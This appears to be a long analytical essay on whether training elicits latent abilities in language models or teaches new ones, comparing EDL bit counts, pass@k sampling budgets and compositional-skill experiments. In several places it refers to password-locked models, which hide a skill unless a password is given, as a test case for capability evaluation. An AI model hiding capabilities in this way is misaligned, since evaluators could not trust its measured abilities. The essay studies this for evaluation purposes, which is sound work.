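With 200 descriptions, the total is about 4 bits for the model that knew all the families and 86 bits for the model that knew none. EDL can therefore distinguish models that accuracy before and after training can't, since all three models start at 5% and end at 100%. This is an improvement on the plant developers' situation.

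The middle column is harder to classify because it falls at first, as in elicitation, then rises, as in new learning. Its total is about 45 bits. Ten families isn't a special number either, since each further family that the model lacks adds about 4 bits. The totals run from 4 to 86 with no large gap that would separate elicitation from new learning. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper with the experiments, refers to the "predominant" learning mechanism, which allows for mixtures like this one. EDL handles them well as long as one asks how much the model was missing and doesn't insist on a yes or no answer.

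The shape of the curve also depends on how many separate things training has to change, whether or not they are new. Suppose a model had 20 skills locked behind 20 unrelated passwords, and each training example unlocked only one of them. EDL per example would rise and then fall, exactly as it would if the model had lacked the skills at the start. Such a model may be rare in practice. When Greenblatt and colleagues gave groups of academic subjects their own passwords, training on one group still improved performance on the others.

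### Bits per trained parameter

The third sign concerns adapters, like those in some of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs. Training an adapter works clearly worse than training all the weights if the adapter has to absorb too much information. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter in elicitation, and at over 1 bit in new learning. For an adapter with a million parameters, that is 10,000 to 100,000 bits in elicitation and more than a million in new learning.

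The higher figure makes sense as a limit on storage. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so an adapter that has absorbed more than 1 bit per parameter may be approaching its capacity. Their estimate is for facts learned in controlled training, and adapters could differ.

An adapter that falls behind at 0.01 bits per parameter can hardly be full in this sense. Donoway and colleagues suggest that in elicitation the data has little new structure left to encode, but they say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is an open question. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers a possible explanation, in which each trained parameter encodes a way to reach knowledge that is already elsewhere in the model. This takes fewer bits than encoding the knowledge itself,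 which would explain why elicitation needs few bits, but not why an adapter should struggle when it is given a few more.

The two ranges also leave a gap between 0.1 and 1 bits per parameter, so a task with a threshold of 0.3 would belong to neither category.

### Changing what the model knew

This evidence would be weak if researchers had only guessed which tasks were elicitation, because they might have been sorting easy tasks from hard ones. So Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a related target task. The target task showed the pattern of new learning in models without this earlier training and the pattern of elicitation in models with it. The training also lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100.

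This improves on the password experiments, where every locked model had the hidden skill. Here the experimenters know that one model had the earlier lessons and the other did not, so when they compare the two on the same task, the difference must come from the lessons. It is also the right sort of difference, because the lessons reverse the direction of the EDL curve as well as lowering the numbers.

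The two patterns appeared in Llama and Qwen models with one to 14 billion weights, and in TinyStories-1B. *Bits That Count* reports tests on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to a comparable level. A few bits from a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

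What the model learned from the multiplication training is less certain. The training presumably also gave it practice in reading numbers and answering with only a number, and some of the drop in its threshold could come from that. A good control would be to give another model the same amount of practice in a different skill, such as subtraction. If that model's threshold fell nearly as far, learning multiplication would explain little of the drop.

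The lessons may not have taught multiplication in a schoolteacher's sense, either. Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, conclude that language models learn shortcuts from some symbols to others, starting with easy ones and adding more complicated ones as training goes on, rather than learning the algorithm. Donoway and colleagues say that EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve, and that the improvement could come from understanding, memorisation or statistical regularities. For many purposes this doesn't matter, since a shortcut that carries over to the target task is still something the model had beforehand, but it may be too strong to say that "the model already had multiplication".

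### New knowledge that costs very little

The experiment shows that prior knowledge makes EDL small. But people who use EDL on a model with an unknown history want to infer prior knowledge from a small EDL, which only works if nothing else makes EDL small.

Suppose a shopkeeper rolls a ten-sided die to choose a one-digit code for the stockroom door, gets a 7, and trains a language model on the question "What is the stockroom code?" with the answer 7. Before training, the model gives each digit a probability of one in ten, so encoding the label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits. After training, it always answers 7, so its test loss is zero. EDL is therefore about 3.32 bits.

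The model can't have known the code, because the shopkeeper chose it after pretraining. Yet its EDL is close to the 3 bits of the first invented run and lower than the 4.32 bits of the plant model that knew every family. The pattern is also wrong, because when the shopkeeper adds more copies of the example, EDL per example falls steadily from 3.32 to 1.66 to 1.11, as it is supposed to do in elicitation.

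The code is a trivial fact, and the model used old skills to read the question and reply with a digit. But a procedure can be taught with just as little information. For example, the same die could choose a multiplier to replace the 3 in the ISBN rule. A model that knows how check digits generally work, and is told that only the multiplier has changed, could identify the new one from a single suitable example, which would again supply 3.32 bits. It could then calculate check digits that nobody had ever used.

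So a small EDL shows that the model was missing little information, but it may still have been missing some. As with program length, a low number of bits is good evidence of elicitation only when the skill clearly could not fit in that many bits. The multiplication experiment provides better evidence than either measure alone, because the untaught model shows roughly how much information the task takes to learn. But a developer with a single finished model usually has no otherwise identical untaught model to compare it with.

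A teacher can also teach something with a low EDL by choosing the inputs well, because EDL counts only the labels and takes the inputs as given. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta et al., 2019) describes a task in which points lie in a row and every point beyond some threshold gets a different label. Two examples are enough to teach the threshold, however many points there are, if the teacher picks the nearest point on each side. With a million points, specifying the threshold takes about 20 bits. A learner that gives both labels even odds, and then puts its threshold between the two points, needs only 2 bits for the labels because the teacher's choice of points supplies the rest of the information.

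Strictly speaking, this violates EDL's assumption that the examples are drawn at random from the same source as the test. But people who write training examples often choose them for how informative they are.

### Whether one label can carry many bits

Donoway and colleagues explain the success of tiny training sets partly by arguing that a yes-or-no label can provide far more than one bit of information. If a learner is considering m possible rules and a single label eliminates all but one, the learner gains log₂ m bits about which rule is correct.

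This can happen, but only when the label is a surprise. Take eight equally likely rules, and an input for which one rule predicts yes and the other seven predict no. If the label is yes, the learner has found the rule and gained log₂ 8 = 3 bits. But it expects this only one time in eight. The other seven times the label is no, which eliminates a single rule and provides log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The average is

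(1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits

However the rules are arranged, a label with two possible values gives at most one bit of information about the rule on average. This is because the average can't exceed the uncertainty about the label itself, which is at most one bit. Donoway and colleagues mistakenly state at one point that the average can be as large as log₂ m even when the uncertainty about the label is small.

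Their formal proposition doesn't support the claim either. It assumes that exactly one rule predicts the observed label and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. Both can hold only if there are as many rules as labels. With a yes-or-no label, there can be only two rules, so the learner gains one bit.

The mistake does not affect EDL. A yes that the learner expected one time in eight adds 3 bits to the sum of losses, so EDL counts all 3 bits, and the paper's appendix says that an example contributes the loss on its label. If anything, the correction helps the argument for elicitation. Ten randomly drawn yes-or-no labels provide at most ten bits on average, so a model that learned from ten of them was probably missing very little. It might have been missing a great deal if ten such labels could routinely carry hundreds of bits.

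### The effect of the training method

EDL is a property of a training run, so it can change even when the model's prior knowledge doesn't. For example, it can change with the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move after each example. The second invented run, with its 9.5 bits, could be the same model as the first, trained on the same examples at a lower learning rate. Its loss would fall more slowly on the first pass and still reach 0.5 bits after enough repetition. The larger EDL would then come from slower training, and it wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned something new.

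The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* reports a more extreme case, in which a two-layer model failed completely at multiplication under standard training, then reached 99% accuracy after researchers added one component to the training. EDL is near zero both when a run teaches a model nothing and when the model could already do the task perfectly. Comparing EDL between two runs therefore makes sense only if both reach the same target performance.

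Donoway and colleagues call this dependence a feature, because training methods differ in how efficiently they extract information from data. They advise researchers to keep the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. The multiplication experiment can follow this sensible advice, but fixing the method doesn't make it neutral, since a learning rate that suits arithmetic may work poorly for translation.

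They also leave reinforcement learning and training on people's preferences for future work. EDL as they define it needs a label for the model to predict, but reinforcement learning provides only a grade for what the model wrote.

### Learning the form of the answer

Tasks usually require an answer in a particular form, such as "The answer is 42" instead of "42". A model that has never seen the form will assign low probability to every word of it at first, then learn it within a few examples. If the form takes 12 bits to encode on the first example and the number takes 3, most of the early EDL comes from the form rather than the arithmetic.

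This can make new learning look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues show that learning the format can make EDL per example drop before the model has acquired much of the skill. The middle column of the plant table has such a drop, from 2.27 bits per description to 0.66 after ten descriptions. A developer who stopped there might conclude that the model had already known all the families, when it had known half of them.

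They recommend scoring only the words that give the answer, or teaching the form beforehand with a prompt or worked examples. Shuffling the labels could also help. This keeps the form but destroys the link between question and answer, so any remaining EDL should come from the form and from how common each label is.

In the plant example, however, the knowledgeable model lacked only the form of the answer. If the developers explain the form in the prompt, this model gets everything right before any training, and its EDL drops from 4.32 bits to zero. The ignorant model's EDL stays at 86 bits. The prompt has already elicited the knowledge, so EDL measures only what the prompt could not supply.

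The figure can also be low when a model learns a new skill that is rarely needed. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule saves Δ bits on a fraction π of the inputs, learning it improves the average loss by only πΔ. If one plant family made up 1% of the descriptions, learning it from scratch would save 4.32 bits on each of those descriptions, but only about 0.04 bits per description on average. Evaluators worried about one dangerous procedure among thousands of harmless ones would have to test it separately.

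EDL measures how many bits of generalizable information a particular model absorbs from a given set of labelled examples when trained with a given method to a stated test loss.

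## A correct answer the model gives once in ten thousand tries

EDL doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but a more direct proposal does. It counts training as elicitation if the base model already gave the right answer occasionally and training only made it more frequent, and as adding something new if the base model never gave it. One can check which applies by asking the base model the same question many times.

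### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared pretrained models with versions that had since had reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models included Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and Qwen2.5 with seven, 14 and 32 billion. Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

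pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Since nobody knows p, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four samples and one correct answer, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is one half.

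The largest k that Yue and colleagues used ranged from 128 to 1,024. The table shows their results for the seven-billion-weight Qwen model on 821 competition problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model nearly three times as likely to be right the first time, but it solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Results were similar for coding and for problems with pictures, though in one batch of coding problems the trained model solved one that the base model missed.

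Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models find solutions they could already reach, and gives them no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. Their test gave the opposite result for a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, which scored well above the base model at every k. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern for factual questions, where the trained models' advantage shrank as k approached 256.

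Yue and colleagues also found that, on two problems, the base model could predict the trained model's solutions well, word by word. This is weaker evidence than it sounds that the base model could write those solutions itself, because a model that gives each of a solution's 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a probability of 90% will write that exact solution only about once in 10^46 attempts. Whether a model can reach an answer therefore has to be defined for a class of answers, such as all correct solutions to a problem, and someone has to decide what the class includes.

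### Why possibility can't draw the line

Language models calculate next-word probabilities with a formula called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Almost every text therefore has some probability, including correct proofs that nobody has found yet. If a model already had every skill it could possibly display, a network with random weights would have every skill, and no training would count as new learning. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that if k, the number of attempts, is astronomically large, even picking word fragments at random would produce a correct solution.

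The settings used to pick a model's words can rule some texts out. Yue and colleagues used a "temperature" of 0.6, which makes likely words likelier, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely words that together make up 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution depends on choosing a word with a probability of 1% over an alternative with 99%, and the rest then follows. Without these settings, the model would find the solution within 100 attempts about 63% of the time. With them, the temperature lowers the 1% to about 0.05% and top-p then removes the word, so a model with the same weights would never find the solution.

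### What a model can practically reach

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a limited budget, rather than on everything it could possibly produce. They say training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set. The type of training doesn't determine which happens. Reinforcement learning may only make existing answers more common, while imitating examples can add new behaviours if the examples come from a better source.

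They distinguish four regimes.

| Regime | The behaviour before training | What can make it reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common in ordinary sampling | Examples or preferences that favour it |
| Tail reweighting | Rare, but turns up in a large number of samples | A signal that picks out the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Needs a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling can't reliably complete | Search, feedback on each step, tools or interaction |
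| Unsupported | Has no probability at all | New information, or a different model or learning process |

Li and Liu count demonstration-covered elicitation and tail reweighting as working within the accessible support. They say that where a behaviour falls depends on the base model, the decoding policy (settings such as temperature), the evaluation signal and the computing budget. They offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept, with no single way to measure it.

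The effect of the budget is easy to calculate. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, so that p is 0.0001.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 64 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

If training makes this answer common, a laboratory that had sampled 64 answers beforehand would probably say the training created the ability, while one that had sampled 100,000 would say the training elicited it.

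Researchers have chosen different cut-offs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats a problem as out of reach if the base model's pass@256 is 40% or less, a success rate below about 0.2% per attempt. It notes that its thresholds "are not fundamental constants". *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of k between 2 and 32, because larger values reward repeated guessing.

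Theory doesn't supply a cut-off either. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's coverage by how often a reference source gives an answer whose probability under the source is at least N times its probability under the model. It proves that sampling about N answers from the model and keeping the best one works well if and only if the source rarely gives such answers. N is the sampling budget, and the theorem applies to whichever N one picks.

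How attempts are evaluated can matter even more than how many there are. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right one time in ten, it will write the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, so sampling whole solutions is impractical. But if a program checks each step and lets the model retry until it is right, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. By picking one option in ten, ten times over, the program supplies about 33 bits of information. That is far too little to teach anyone mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from the model. The same may be true when a model has two familiar skills but never combines them when sampled.

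### How far reweighting can go

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. If training maximises the average reward minus β times this penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another), the best possible result is

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(R(y)/β)

Here p(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and q(y) is the answer's probability after training. The symbol ∝ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1.

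Suppose a correct answer to the problem the model solves once in 10,000 tries earns 10β more reward than a wrong one. For example, correct answers might earn 1 and wrong ones 0, with β equal to 0.1. Since e^10 is about 22,026, the correct answers get a weight of 0.0001 × 22,026, or about 2.2, while the wrong ones keep their weight of about 1. The probability of a correct answer is then 2.2/3.2, or about 69%.

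With an advantage of 5β, the model would give the correct answer only 1.5% of the time. Li and Liu point out that a skill can therefore seem to appear suddenly when training has only shifted probability towards answers the model already gave.

But the formula doesn't set a point at which elicitation ends. An answer's probability would rise from one in a trillion to about 91% if its reward advantage were 30β. Only a probability of exactly zero cannot rise, so the problem with possibility returns.

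It also describes the best possible outcome of training, which a real run may not reach. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain one reason. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With groups of eight, which Yue and colleagues used, a problem with a success rate of 0.0001 would produce a correct answer in about one group in 1,250. The model could still improve on that problem by learning from easier ones, but training would seldom reward the rare answer itself.

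In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then added a teacher's solutions for 20 problems that the model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and did this in each of three rounds, with reinforcement learning after each round. Pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the base models.

By the sampling test, these models learned something new. But about 60 worked solutions is very little teaching, and in the password experiments, success after so few examples was a sign of elicitation. The teacher may have shown the models new methods or made them more likely to use methods they already had but hardly ever tried.

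### Lucky answers

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average, and would have a 64% chance of at least one correct answer in 1,024 tries. Success at large k may therefore be luck.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems that has only 30 different answers. The base model solved all of the problems when given 8,192 attempts at each. Blind guessing among the 30 answers would solve 99.9% of them with 200 attempts at each, so the perfect score is no evidence of skill. For the same reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison.

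Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts. On AIME, they found sound solutions to five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case. Their coding results are also unlikely to be luck, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Guessing probably doesn't explain most of what they found, although they checked only a small part of the mathematics by hand.

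In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if another language model also judged its reasoning correct. Both papers tested a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights and a version of it trained with a method called DAPO. The base model eventually overtook the trained one on AIME when Yue and colleagues marked only the final answers, but the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 when Wen and colleagues marked the reasoning as well. The judge may have made mistakes, but this difference is what one would expect if reach depends on the evaluation signal.

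Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting, alongside pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On problems that differed from those used in training, their base model solved 14.9% in at least one-fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After training with GRPO, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%. Lucky guesses add little to this measure. However, a correct answer that comes once in 10,000 tries adds nothing, even if the reasoning is sound, and τ, like k, is a matter of choice.

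### Budgets that people actually have

Defenders of accessible support can reply that only practical budgets matter. Nobody can sample 10^46 answers, and a safety evaluator wants to know what people could get from a model with the resources they have. This is a good reply, especially where a program can check the answers. Someone who can run and automatically test 10,000 attempts at a piece of code can use a skill that succeeds once in 10,000 tries.

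The budget then has to cover checking answers as well as sampling them. If each answer took a week-long experiment to check, checking 10,000 of them one at a time would take 192 years. Budgets also change over time. If sampling became 100 times cheaper, a laboratory that could afford 100 attempts could now afford 10,000, and its chance of seeing the rare answer would rise from 1% to 63%. It might then have to reclassify last year's new learning as elicitation, though neither model had changed. That is acceptable when judging what people can do with a model today, but it is a strange way to decide what training put into the model.

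A test with a practical budget of attempts can also miss skills that the model certainly has. A password-locked model may never give a good answer in thousands of attempts without the password, yet show the skill as soon as the password is in the prompt. The prompt therefore belongs on Li and Liu's list of factors that affect reach. A test with 1,000 attempts would also count as absent the facts that a probe found but that never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

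### Reinforcement learning on unfinished models

Reinforcement learning may not always lower pass@k at large k. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a model with one billion weights and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. In the copy saved after four billion of the planned 50 billion word fragments, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on the school mathematics test GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 also rose substantially. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same training questions first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model the solutions, leaving it little to discover through reinforcement learning.

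Bansal and colleagues describe the rise in both scores as an expansion of what the model can do. The rise shows that reinforcement learning can improve more than the first attempt, but there are reasons for caution. The early copies failed to improve with some random seeds, and the reported results come from the seeds that worked. The gains were weaker on harder mathematics. The base models also had eight worked examples in their prompts and the trained models had none, so the models being compared differed in their prompts as well as their weights.

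The largest k was also only 32. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has a pass@32 of about 3% and a pass@4,096 of about 98%. If training raised its success rate to 5%, pass@32 would jump to 81%, although the model could already have solved the problem with more attempts. The limit may also explain an apparent conflict with Yue and colleagues, who saw base models catch up on mathematics even without fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Some of their curves crossed only when k was in the hundreds. Testing whether the same would happen here would require sampling the unfinished models many more times.

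Repeatedly sampling a model with the same prompt and decoding settings lets us estimate the chance that at least one answer in a given number of attempts will pass a particular check.

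## Two string operations and their combination

A model can be good at every step of a task and still never complete it, no matter how many answers we sample. Qu (2026) studies this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 8 becomes 1. The table shows the results of applying them to 48213 in both orders.

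| Order | After the first operation | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| F, then G | 82134 | 12134 |
| G, then F | 78213 | 82137 |

The result depends on the order of the operations, so a model that can perform both still has to apply them in the right order and use the output of the first as the input to the second.

Qu trained three language models, each with between one and two billion weights, on F and G separately. The models then did each operation almost perfectly on new strings. Qu also gave them 150 problems that combined F and G in sequences of two to four steps, and sampled 64 answers to each problem from each model. Since each model failed all 9,600 attempts, its average success rate on these problems is probably below one in 3,000.

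Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning on mixed problems. Two still solved none of the 150 problems, but the third, Gemma, was right 48% of the time. Whether Gemma learned a new skill seems to depend on whether a model that can do F and G separately already has the skill of doing one after the other.

### Learning to combine known functions

Qu adapted the task from Yuan, Chen and colleagues, who argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach new skills by combining old ones. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, such as by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. They first taught Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, what each function does. After that, they gave it only the names, so it had to remember what the functions do to solve a problem like func_2(func_16(x)).

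They split the functions into two groups, trained on combinations from one group and tested on combinations from the other, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising particular pairs. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions raised its score on unseen combinations of three from 5% to about 30%, and on combinations of four from 1% to 15%. After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model scored about 90% on those but near zero on combinations of three or more.

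The type of training mattered too. Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes solutions and is then trained to imitate the correct ones. When trained this way on the same pairs, the model never scored above 2.6% on combinations of three.

Another language model sorted the mistakes on combinations of three. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, the model ignored part of the combination more than half the time, for example by working out one function and stopping. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function. The training also helped with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A model trained on simple Countdown arithmetic scored 17% on problems with three numbers. Adding reinforcement learning on the string functions, but none on Countdown, raised the score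 to 35%. A model with the string training but no Countdown training failed completely.

This is good evidence that the model learned something general about combining functions. I would give less weight to the results from repeated sampling, which Yuan and colleagues call clear evidence of a new skill. On combinations of five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. But the lead can also grow when training only makes a rare answer more common. If training raised an answer's frequency from one try in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the lead would grow from 0.1 points with one attempt to about 63 with 1,024, even though the model could already give the answer before training.

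### Experiments that disagree

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with arithmetic. They replaced the numbers 0 to 10 with arbitrary symbols and trained a small Qwen model to solve problems of two to five steps, such as "add this, then multiply by that". They then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five problems, where the answer to one problem became a number in the next. The model improved substantially on these chains if its earlier training had included some chains of two problems, but otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems. They say this is in tension with what Yuan and colleagues found.

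In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) agree with Yuan and colleagues, but only for models that have already practised the component skills. They invented thousands of people and asked questions such as what job someone's business partner does. To answer, a model had to combine facts it had memorised in training with facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled a model's score on these questions if it had already practised both recalling facts and reading them from the prompt, but helped much less if it had practised only one of the two.

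*OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never gave the models a reason to combine skills. Their own model also failed on longer combinations when they trained it only on single functions, so the two results agree on this point.

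He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison with common data structures in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. One single operation is to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single insertions and deletions barely improved the model's performance on sequences that mixed the two. Much as before training, the model did worse the more often a sequence switched between them. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations. A small trial with software tools showed the same pattern for single and multiple function calls.

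Differences in how often each model solved combinations before reinforcement learning explain much of the disagreement, because reinforcement learning needs some correct answers to reward. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model could already sometimes solve. The model that Cheng and colleagues had taught only the separate parts scored 28% on unseen combinations before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with chains of three, which may have been too hard for a model that had never seen a chain of two.

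Gemma also fits this explanation. Qu later found in the training logs that, before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts. Training seems to have built on these few successes, although Qu gives no matching figure for the two models that stayed at zero. With so few correct answers to start from, luck may also have played a part.

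On this account, reinforcement learning made combinations reliable if the model had already produced them by chance, and had no effect if it hadn't. This helps when planning a training run, but it doesn't tell us whether the model could already combine the operations before training, because with one success in 21,000 attempts, the answer depends on how many samples are drawn.

In the work by Cheng and colleagues, two tests of the same starting model conflict more clearly. The model improved significantly after training on only 50 combined questions, and in the password experiments such quick improvement was a sign of elicitation. But after fuller reinforcement learning, the trained model stayed well ahead of the untrained one even with 512 attempts per question, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign of a new skill.

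### Having a part

Qu also varied what the models learned before reinforcement learning. Some received 100 or 300 worked combinations after training on F and G separately. Others trained only on F separately, and G first appeared in their worked combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts at the 150 test problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
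|---|---|---|---|
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G separately, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G separately, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F separately, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F separately, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

The two rows with 100 combinations are the best evidence that knowing the parts helps. All of these models were given the same 100 examples, but only those that had learned G separately could solve any test problems afterwards. As in the multiplication experiment, the difference must come from the earlier training, in this case on G.

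What the models learned from the examples is less certain. Only 22 sequences of two to four steps use both F and G, so 300 examples could show each of them more than a dozen times. A model might do well by learning those 22 procedures, without learning how to combine operations in general. Yuan and colleagues rule this out by testing on functions that never appeared in their training combinations.

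The last row is odd. Before reinforcement learning, these models got G right at most 1% of the time when Qu asked them to do it alone, even though they had used it correctly inside some complete solutions. So whether they seem to have G depends on whether you test it by itself or look at their solutions.

One possible reason is that every single-operation problem in the models' training involved F, so they may have learned to rotate the string whenever a problem had just one step. In that case they could do G but did not apply it when it was the only step. The evidence for this is thin. Before reinforcement learning, the models also failed at the combinations more than 99% of the time, so they may have been bad at G in any problem. After it, they solved 17% to 40% of the combinations and must have been using G regularly, but the scores for G alone come from before that training. Testing them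 on G alone after reinforcement learning would show whether they really do worse on it alone than in combinations.

The opposite case is better established. Two models could do F and G nearly perfectly when asked for one at a time, and never managed both in one solution. He and colleagues offer some theory about how this can happen. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

chance of failing a sequence ≤ C × ε

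where ε is the error rate on isolated operations, and C measures how much more often situations come up in the sequences than in the isolated tests. If the same situations come up equally often in both, C is the number of steps. A model that gets 0.1% of isolated operations wrong would then fail a ten-step sequence at most 1% of the time.

But suppose every sequence contains one situation that makes up only 1% of the isolated tests, such as deleting an item from a list that already contains duplicates. C is then at least 100, and a model that scores 99% on the isolated tests could still fail on every sequence, since all its errors could fall on that one situation.

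That can't explain Qu's result, because G receives a five-digit string whether it comes first or second, and the models handled new strings almost perfectly. The formula therefore predicts few failures, but Qu saw only failures. It probably fails because it assumes that a model's chance of getting an operation right depends only on the operation and its input, not on where the operation comes in the solution. For these models, doing G in the middle of a solution seems to have been a different task from doing G alone.

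So "the model has G" can mean that it does G on request, or that it does G when a longer solution requires it, and neither guarantees the other. Anyone who claims a model had all the parts of a skill has to say how they tested for the parts, just as they do for the skill itself.

### Choosing the parts

Even with a good test for each part, somebody has to decide what the parts are. Yuan and colleagues describe their 25 functions as atomic, meaning that they can't be divided further. But one of them rotates a string n times in a loop, which is Qu's F repeated n times. Another adds a reversed copy of a string to its end, turning "abc" into "abccba", which combines two other functions on their list, reversing a string and joining two strings. Judging by their own list, the model was already combining functions before the lessons on combination began.

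Krishnamurthy and colleagues have the same difficulty. They say one model had no examples of composition, but it had practised sequences of up to five additions and multiplications. It had never used the answer to one problem in the next, but whether it had combined skills depends on whether solving a whole problem or doing a single addition counts as one skill.

One might hope that some operations are simple in themselves. F and G look like good candidates, but consider a third operation, H, which adds 3 to the *second* digit. Someone who has only F and G can do H in six steps, by rotating once, applying G, and rotating four more times:

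48213 → 82134 → 12134 → 21341 → 13412 → 34121 → 41213

The only change is that the 8 became a 1. H is therefore a fairly long combination of F and G. But someone who starts with F and H can also do G in six steps, by rotating four times, applying H and rotating once more. For them, H is the simple operation and G is the combination. Nothing about the strings makes either starting pair more correct than the other.

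This leads to a dilemma. If a combination of old parts counts as an old skill, training hardly ever teaches anything new, because almost any skill breaks down into simpler steps. G itself consists of reading a digit, adding 3, dropping the ten if there is one, and writing the result back.

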